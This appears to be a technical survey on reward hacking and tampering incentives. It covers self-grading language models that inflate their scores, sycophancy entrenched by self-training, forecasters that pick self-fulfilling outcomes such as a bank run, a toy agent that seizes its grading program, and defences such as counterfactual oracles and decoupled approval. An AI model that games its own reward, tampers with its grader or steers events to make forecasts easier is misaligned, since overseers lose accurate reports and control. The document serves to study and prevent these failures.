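Scores can inflate without any training. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly scores, criticises and revises it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies this with essays, where the writer and the evaluator can be the same model under different prompts. The evaluator's scores kept rising while the quality of the essays, judged by human preference, stalled or fell. The model revised the essays to satisfy the evaluator, and its revisions increasingly exploited the evaluator's errors. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with the less capable GPT-3.5.

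Suppose that each time the summariser revises its summary, it adds a confident phrase that raises the score it gives itself by 0.05 but leaves the true quality at 0.6. After eight revisions, the score would be 1, and the model would have no incentive to look for the remaining mistakes.

Repeated refinement significantly improves output on tasks like coding, but the gains may come from the extra attempts rather than the model's criticism. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers attributed to critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that picking the best of eight direct revisions, made without a written critique, was a strong competitor to revising in response to a critique, and possibly better. A fair test of self-criticism therefore has to give the comparison model the same number of attempts.

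### Letting the judge change with the model

If a judge shares its parameters with the model being trained, every update to the model also changes the judge. This can help or do great harm, depending on how reliable the judge's grades are.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, found that it helped. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations. Each conversation comes with its own list of criteria, 11 on average, each worth a certain number of points. The model decided separately whether its response met each criterion, and its reward was

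S = points earned / total positive points available

Some criteria deduct points for mistakes, and the program keeps S between 0 and 1. As with Intuitor, training reinforces the responses that score above the average for their prompt.

| Model | Score on the hard questions, graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as grader | 0.486 to 0.500 |

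The model graded leniently. On the hard questions, it scored the untrained model's responses at 0.288, about twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. It still learned, because training compared responses to the same prompt, so leniency towards all of them cancelled out. Its agreement with physicians' judgements did not decline during training, but its responses became longer and less readable.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on its own verdicts can make it worse when those verdicts are unreliable. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe responses, using its own yes-or-no verdicts, and reversed some of these to reduce how often they agreed with GPT-5's. With no verdicts reversed, agreement started at 84.8%, and the share of responses that GPT-5 approved rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over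 three rounds. The share barely changed when agreement started at 80.6%, fell by 13.3 points when agreement started at 72.1%, and fell to 11.6% when agreement started at 17.0%.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen judge to see how much of this damage came from the judge getting worse. The first update was the same in both cases. At 72.1% agreement, the share of approved responses then fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Without the freeze, updates based on bad verdicts worsened both the responses and the next round's verdicts.

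No sharp threshold applies to every model. The share of approved responses from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any reversed verdicts. Limiting updates in the directions that most affected the model's judgements kept the share at 84.4%.

A judge's grades can also be stable but wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained models to misbehave, then trained them further on their own outputs. In one method, the model scored each response and put the score in front of it. In another, the model wrote an improved version of the response. They also selected responses by the model's confidence or by agreement between differently formatted answers.

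Across all the methods that produced new training examples, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, fell in only 25%. On average, self-scoring raised sycophancy by 6.0 percentage points and self-refinement raised it by 7.8, while training on the model's own responses without scoring or revision left it almost unchanged.

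Africa and Mani suggest that a behaviour persists through this kind of training if the model shows it consistently. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Selecting responses with an outside reward model produced the same pattern, so the problem is not limited to self-judgement. Models that had already had ordinary training on human preferences showed almost no increase in sycophancy.

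### Paying for accurate grades

A self-grade adds information only if it separates good work from bad. Suppose half of the summariser's drafts are good. If it approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, 80% of the approved drafts are good. If it approves 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones, only 53% of the approved drafts are good, hardly better than the 50% expected from picking at random.

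Without special training, models tend to resemble the second judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked a model to write a mathematical proof and then assess it. It tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Their remedy was to reward the model for agreeing with that verifier. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and let s′ be the model's own score. The reward for a properly formatted response is

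R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m rates the model's written analysis of its proof. The table applies this rule to the summariser, assuming an accurate verifier that can give any score from 0 to 1, and a perfect analysis (m = 1).

| Summary and self-grade | Reward if the grade is the reward | Reward under the verifier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Work, grade 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Work, grade 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
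| Fake, grade 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake, grade 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The model now loses reward when it inflates its grade, and it earns more by admitting that a summary is worthless than by hiding it. But the rule does not encourage the model to express mild doubt. If the model thought a proof had a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, claiming a score of 1 would earn an average of 0.6 on the accuracy part of the reward, while claiming 0.5 would earn 0.5.

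When the trained model wrote 32 proofs of the same problem, the one it scored highest was much better than average by the verifier's standards. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports that rewarding accurate self-criticism similarly improved a model's grading of its own answers. After initial fine-tuning, the model marked only 4% of its answers as wrong. With the added reward, it marked 21%, closer to the true figure of 29%. Using the model's step-by-step criticism directly as a reward brought no reliable improvement.

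### Why checking can be easier than producing

The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is also a language model, so its verdicts need checking too. Human experts scored a first set of proofs, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores. It could match a low score by citing a flaw that didn't exist, so the researchers trained a second checker to decide whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores were no less accurate.

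Checking whether one alleged flaw exists is easier than finding it in a long proof, and finding a flaw is often easier than writing a correct proof. Checks can also be repeated. If one check has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance. Shao, Luo and colleagues used repeated checks to label new proofs, and in their last two rounds this replaced human labelling entirely. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert opinion. The finished system, which used the same model to write and check proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as judged by human experts.

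The calculation fails if the model cannot recognise a flaw, because that flaw will pass all 64 checks. Checking can also become harder as models improve. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports that larger models are better at telling good answers from bad, but that the mistakes in their own answers may also be subtler. The gap between producing and checking answers therefore does not necessarily grow as models improve.

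### Anchoring the judgement from outside

Summaries and essays don't have the strict logic of a proof, so developers often look for another standard that the model cannot change. Ye and colleagues, for example, had criteria written for each medical question. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own criteria may choose a few trivial ones. A summariser could require only that its summary be in English and then give itself full marks. The paper's remedy is to also reward the response for meeting a trusted outside list of criteria.

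Criteria that a model proposes can still carry useful information. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model's reasoning improved steadily when its only reward came from criteria it had proposed. When the rewards were random scores instead, the model failed to improve and its accuracy dropped suddenly after about 200 updates. The gains therefore depended on what the criteria measured, unlike the gains that random rewards have produced on some maths benchmarks.

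*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, combines a self-judgement with a check of the final answer. A copy of the model compares each line of reasoning with the others in its group, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The method adds each line's average result to its reward for a correct answer. As long as the order of presentation doesn't affect the verdicts, the results in a group always average 0.5, so the copy cannot raise every score by grading leniently. The check on the answer matters because the copy can still prefer the wrong reasoning.

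Some tasks, such as writing research reports, have no final answer to check. On these tasks, the Chinese company Moonshot has its large open model Kimi K2 act as its own critic, while also training it on tasks with checkable answers. The added training helps only if good judgement carries over from the checkable tasks to the others. *Reward Engine* tests the judge itself by trying a proposed reward on counterexamples, making sure that each repair still handles the earlier cases, and freezing the reward before using it.

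## Predictions that influence what they predict

What happens after a forecast eventually shows how good it was. This standard is outside the forecaster's control only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When people act on a forecast, it helps determine the outcome it is scored against, so the goal of accuracy becomes self-referential.

### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for an event whose true chance is q. It then pays a penalty equal to the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

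q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how far the announcement is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If the announcement cannot affect q, the forecaster controls only the first term and does best to announce p = q. A scoring rule is "proper" if no announcement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and "strictly proper" if every other announcement does worse. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Language models are trained on text with this rule.

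If announcing a forecast p affects the event, the event's true chance q becomes a function of the forecast, q = f(p). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct once its own effect is counted. The forecast now affects both terms of the penalty, so the forecaster can also lower its penalty by making the event more predictable.

### A bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If it announces less than 30%, customers stay calm and the true chance is 2%. If it announces 30% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%.

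| Announced chance | True chance | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 29% | 2% | 0.0729 | 0.0196 | 0.0925 |
| 30% | 99% | 0.4761 | 0.0099 | 0.4860 |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Both 2% and 99% are fixed points, but a forecaster that minimises its expected penalty announces 99% and causes the run. The announcement is accurate. The forecaster chooses it because the outcome is slightly easier to predict at 99% than at 2%, not because it prefers runs. The logarithmic rule leads to the same choice, with expected penalties of 0.098 for 2% and 0.056 for 99%.

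Other situations have no fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run is 50% if the newspaper announces less than 30%, but an announcement of 30% or more prompts the government to guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance to 2%. Every announcement is wrong. The best-scoring one is 30%, which overstates the danger and makes a run unlikely by triggering the guarantee. A continuous function f always has at least one fixed point, but this one drops from 50% to 2% when the announcement reaches 30%.

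### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from "performative utterances", a term in the philosophy of language for statements that change the world by being made. In one example from the 2020 paper, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

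Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Its performative risk is its average loss ℓ on that data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produced. Stability does not account for the different data that another model would have produced.

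Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. In a simplified version, a model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is then ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures the prediction's influence. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4, the stable model predicts 0.60 and the true probability is also 0.60, while the optimal model predicts 0.80 and the true probability is 0.68.

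| Model | Announced chance | True chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Optimal | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |

The optimal model is wrong by 12 percentage points, but its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, and this more than makes up for the error.

Developers often retrain a model when its data changes. If the coin model starts at 50% and is retrained on the results of each forecast, its forecasts rise to 56%, 58.4% and 59.4%, approaching the stable 60%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the deposit-guarantee example, a newspaper that announced yesterday's true chance each day would alternate between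 2% and 50% forever. Under conditions similar to those for convergence, stable models are also close to optimal ones, so retraining gives nearly the lowest possible risk.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask which rules would make a forecaster announce a fixed point. Their own bank-run example has a smooth response:

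f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, announcing 10% or 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, so the best-scoring forecast overstates the danger it creates.

The paper proves that this is the usual case. For every strictly proper rule, there is a situation with a single fixed point where some other announcement scores better, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. This is because the first term of the squared-error penalty is at its minimum at a fixed point, so a tiny change in the announcement barely reduces accuracy. But the change also moves the true chance, and moving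 it away from 50% lowers the second term. A fixed point can be the best report if the true chance doesn't respond to small changes, as in the newspaper example with the 30% threshold.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance of the announcement from 50%. In the coin example, the error equals this limit, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues with five outcomes and 948 random linear functions, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities, treated as points in space, was 0.10.

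With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But its penalties for errors must vary enormously across the range of probabilities. A model trained with it might predict well near two-thirds and badly near one-half, because the rule would barely penalize errors there. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error completely.

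Even a rule that produces accurate reports may favour a harmful fixed point. When there are several fixed points, the special rule for two outcomes favours either the highest or the lowest. A designer could change this by adding a penalty that depends only on the outcome. In the newspaper example, adding a penalty of 0.02 for every run raises the total expected penalty to 0.0200 for announcing 2% and 0.0297 for announcing 99%, so the forecaster does better by announcing 2%. The rule is still strictly proper for events that the forecaster can't influence. But it gives the forecaster a goal of preventing runs when it can influence them, and the designer must decide in advance which outcomes to penalise.

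Forecasters can also have a reason to lie when someone uses their forecasts to choose between actions. Suppose an adviser knows that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 1% chance. The client will choose the project with the higher forecast and penalize the adviser for that forecast's squared error. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the client chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser claims that A has no chance, the client chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.0099. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between several forecasters, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the client toward an outcome that is equally easy for everyone to predict.

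### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019, is about what a powerful prediction machine might do when its makers only want accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists two of the dangers in the story: the machine's answers may be self-fulfilling, and it may make the world easier to predict.

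Whether a real system would choose predictions for their influence on outcomes depends on how its developers train it. A system that optimises over its influence considers each possible prediction, works out what would happen if it announced that prediction, and chooses the one that would score best. Training that only fits past data doesn't involve this comparison. It adjusts the system's predictions towards outcomes that have already happened, which no new announcement can change.

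In the newspaper example, a system trained during a calm period would announce 2%, and the calm would continue. Trained during a panic, it would announce 99% and prolong the panic. The system can therefore make self-fulfilling forecasts, but it doesn't select the fixed point that is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training potentially safer for that reason. They show that several methods, including repeated retraining and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight, lead to fixed points or come close to them.

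In practice, this difference can easily disappear. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a predictor on past data, and one announces a 2% chance of a run while the other announces 99%. The developer publishes forecasts from each for a year and keeps the version with the smaller errors. That will probably be the version that causes runs, although neither version compared the effects of its announcements. A predictor might also anticipate how later training will change it and move straight to the fixed point that the training would eventually reach.

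None of this requires self-knowledge. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a machine with only a rough "outside view" of itself. If it learned that a certain forecasting system's gloomy predictions usually come true, it might make another gloomy prediction without a detailed model of its own workings. Demski also connects the parable to inner optimisers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals. If training on past data happened to produce one that pursued accuracy in general, it could try to influence events even though its training never rewarded this.

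A predictor with a good record of accuracy may still be influencing what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes (no efficient test can tell them apart). Accuracy among existing users can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider an app whose existing users adapt to its predictions and make them come true. In the worst case, the wider population adapts in ways that make the predictions false, so the developers see high accuracy among their users but get poor accuracy elsewhere.

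Experiments in this literature have used simpler systems than language models. Perdomo and colleagues combined real data with simulated reactions to a classifier, while Rodemann and colleagues used data on job training in which places depended on predictions. Neither experiment tests whether a language model learns to steer events through its forecasts. Ordinary pretraining creates no direct incentive to do so, because the text is fixed before the model predicts it. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts would create one if the reward came from outcomes that those forecasts had affected.

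### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the incentive altogether. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The training procedure works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. A separate mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone. This is an "erasure event".
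3. If the answer stays hidden, the developers wait for the outcome and score the answer against it.
4. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no score.

Let e be the probability of erasure and q₀ the chance of a bank run when nobody sees the forecast. Under squared error, the expected penalty is

e × [(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)]

The announcement doesn't affect q₀, so the oracle does best to announce p = q₀, however small e is. If q₀ is 2%, it announces 2%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram that has two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The diagram has no path from the first copy to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world in which people read its answer. Counterfactual reward functions, discussed earlier, use the same idea.

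The method needs many forecasts when erasure is rare. If the mechanism hides 1% of answers and the chance of a run is 2%, a run appears in the oracle's scored data about once in 5,000 forecasts. People also have to do without the hidden answers, and they have to behave normally when no forecast appears. If customers take a missing forecast in the newspaper as a bad sign, the oracle learns from a panic that the erasure caused.

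A second drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. This can be useful for warnings. In the deposit-guarantee example, the oracle would announce a 50% chance of a run, the government would act, and the chance would fall to 2%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prophecy. But the oracle can also do harm without having any incentive to. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 35%, it would announce 35%, and in the original example this announcement would raise the chance to 99%.

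*Counterfactual Planning* describes a version in which the answer is erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Nobody has to go without an answer, but the result depends on how well the system models a world without that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. An oracle that picks one of 16 prepared answers transmits only four bits, which leaves little room for manipulative wording, but this would not prevent the bank run because a single bit is enough to convey whether the risk is above 30%.

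### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes a more ambitious kind of oracle, called "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

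The data records verified measurements as facts, but it records most text only as something that someone wrote. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the text's claims are true, which should keep it from simply imitating people's writing, including any goals or deception in it.

The second requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. Otherwise, a Predictor could have an incentive to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does. The requirement also forbids choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, as the developer with two bank forecasters did. Later outcomes may enter the data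 for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues express part of this requirement as a symmetry. In their example, a marker on a line moves one step left or right, and the chance of a step to the right equals the announced chance, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any announcement in that range is accurate. A predictor could keep the marker near position 5, with accurate forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because its forecasts at positions 4 and −4 must be mirror images, and the predictor above announces 75% at both. The symmetry still allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

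The Predictor can nevertheless forecast the effects of its answers. Training teaches it to estimate the chance of an event y, given information x, if the system were to publish the answer q. The published answer should then satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" means that the system sets the answer itself. This is the fixed-point condition again. If several answers satisfy it, ordinary code outside the Predictor, the "scaffold", chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. In the newspaper example, a rule that prefers less harm would select 2%.

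If no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold may publish one that comes close. In the deposit-guarantee example, if answers must be whole percentages, the closest is 29%, which is 21 points below the 50% chance of a run that would follow from announcing it. Announcing 30% would be wrong by 28 points but would cut the chance of a run to 2%. Choosing the answer with the smallest error would therefore make a run much more likely, so the designers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for safety.

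A guardrail also checks each answer before release. The Predictor estimates how much publishing the answer would raise the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of a specified harm compared with publishing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. If the chance of a run is 2% when nothing is published, announcing 99% would raise the log-odds by about 8.5, while announcing 2% would not raise them.

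The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that consistently understated harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces such a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

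The argument that R is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot can do widespread harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors could have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm of flattery in every conversation, the share could be close to 1%. A bank run may need only one bad announcement, so the argument gives little reason to think one is unlikely.

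Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, since training then has no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training losses, which could disprove a claim that R is small but not prove it. The paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The design calls for training a Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on the new data and objective could provide early evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy.

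## Goals set by a person's judgement of the agent's outputs

People can check a forecast against what happens, but much of the work they want from an agent has no such test, or has one that comes too late or that the agent can falsify. A designer can instead have a person judge each output and make that judgement the agent's goal. The person may consider the output's likely consequences but doesn't wait to see the actual ones. This removes some of the agent's reasons to interfere with its reward. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the judge can recognize, and gives it a reason to impress the judge.

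### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such an agent in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on predicted ratings. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think about each decision, powerful computers and a staff of assistants.

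Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the person who judges its actions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine. Billions of these decisions could together make Arthur a much stronger player than Hugh. Arthur could also help design a better overseer for its successor.

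Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 0.999 to a needless detour, Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano argues that mistakes in this design do limited damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but it doesn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals against his wishes. Arthur will also change its own design if Hugh would approve.

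### Indirect normativity

Approval-direction is closely related to "indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. *Indirect decision theory*, another of Christiano's essays, gives a short version of such a goal:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

A goal can be defined as the result a specified deliberation would reach, even if the deliberation never takes place. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines a goal of this kind. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions.

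*Abstract approval-direction* compares an agent that maximises a utility function U with one that maximises V(a), the extent to which its operator would, on reflection, consider action a good. Under U, the imagined judge has to assess entire worlds, including their distant futures, which may take so much reflection that the judge's priorities change. Someone who thought for long enough might care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. Judging a single action, as V requires, may take only a few hours.

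U is also an ordinary goal about the world, so an agent that pursues it has the usual reasons to gain resources and resist correction. If the designer specifies the deliberation wrongly, the agent will resist attempts to fix the mistake.

### No reward for later control

Suppose the agent that writes summaries can spend one step taking over the grading program. It earns nothing on that step, but the program then returns 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the agent's options are as follows.

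| Choice at this step | Expected total reward | Overseer's rating of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and keep working | 6 | 0.6 |
| Take over the grading program | 9 | 0 |

An approval-directed agent chooses each action only by that action's rating, not by the scores it could get later. The overseer doesn't approve of takeovers, so the agent does its work instead of taking over the program that scores it, even if it is certain that the takeover would succeed and that nobody would notice. An agent that maximises its total reward takes over the program because of the high scores that would follow.

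This reasoning assumes that the action can't affect its own rating. In one version of Christiano's design, Hugh may enter a rating after the fact, and Arthur tries to predict it. Arthur's action can affect that rating, so Arthur may favour an action that would lead Hugh to rate it highly. Christiano expects this version to behave much better than AIXI but would not use it when the stakes are high. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the operator scores only a small share of actions, and the system learns to choose every action as if it will be scored. This saves the operator time, but a corrupted score would still mislead the system.

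### Learning from rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn when any reward it observes may be false. Their model, a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes

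R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C then makes the observed reward 1 in that state, whatever the true reward, and leaves rewards in normal states unchanged. The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it would have if it had known the true situation from the start.

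Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with one in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and any gain in one is offset by an equal loss in the other.

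In the mirror image of the summariser's usual case, honest work is really worth 0.4 and faking 1. In both cases, the summariser observes 0.6 for working and 1 for faking.

| Policy | Regret per step in the usual case | Regret per step in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always fake | 0.6 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No policy can guarantee a regret below 0.3, which is half the worst figure.

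The theorem allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones, but Everitt and colleagues also prove that agents can do badly even when only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. In some environments of this kind with n risky states, an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 with ten risky states. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward has the same regret, because nothing in its evidence distinguishes an excellent state from a corrupt one.

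Choosing at random among high-reward states can make an agent less likely to pick one whose reward is corrupt. If 50 states show high rewards and one of them is corrupt, an agent that picks among them at random chooses the corrupt state 2% of the time, while an agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward may choose it every time.

### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while in that state. If a shower damages a robot's reward sensor, the robot's only evidence about the shower's value comes from the damaged sensor. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about the value of states it is not in, for example by reading stories about them, watching an expert choose between them, or receiving a careful human evaluation of them.

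Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. If the agent receives reports in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the reports must be true, since a false report would require both states to be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would receive a report about each state only in that state. It could rule out only the possibility that both reports were false, which leaves three possible reward functions.

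If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, for example, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four are true and a majority vote gives the right answer. This works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not for a supervisor who makes the same misjudgement wherever the agent asks.

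### Judging an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the same idea to approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the overseer to rate the other, k. The rating then makes k more or less likely in future:

change in policy parameters = α × (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

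Here δ(s, k) is the overseer's true rating of k in state s, c is any corruption of the rating, and α sets the size of the update. The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. If the corruption adds the same amount for every query, c depends only on a. The agent drew k independently of a, and ∇ log π(k | s) averages to zero over the policy's choices of k, so the corruption cancels out on average.

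Suppose faking now also trips a switch that adds 1 to the rating received at that step, and the summariser currently fakes half the time.

| | Average rating if the agent rates what it did | Average rating with a separate query |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Fake | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

With a separate query, the switch raises both averages equally, so working keeps its lead of 0.6 and training makes working more common. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering.

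The method fails if the corruption favours certain queries. If faking installed a grader that gave 1 to fakes and 0 to honest work, the averages would be 0.5 for faking and 0.3 for working, and training would favour faking. The proof also assumes that the overseer understands the environment well enough to rate actions correctly.

### Tampering in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback the agent receives. The agent can change this feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

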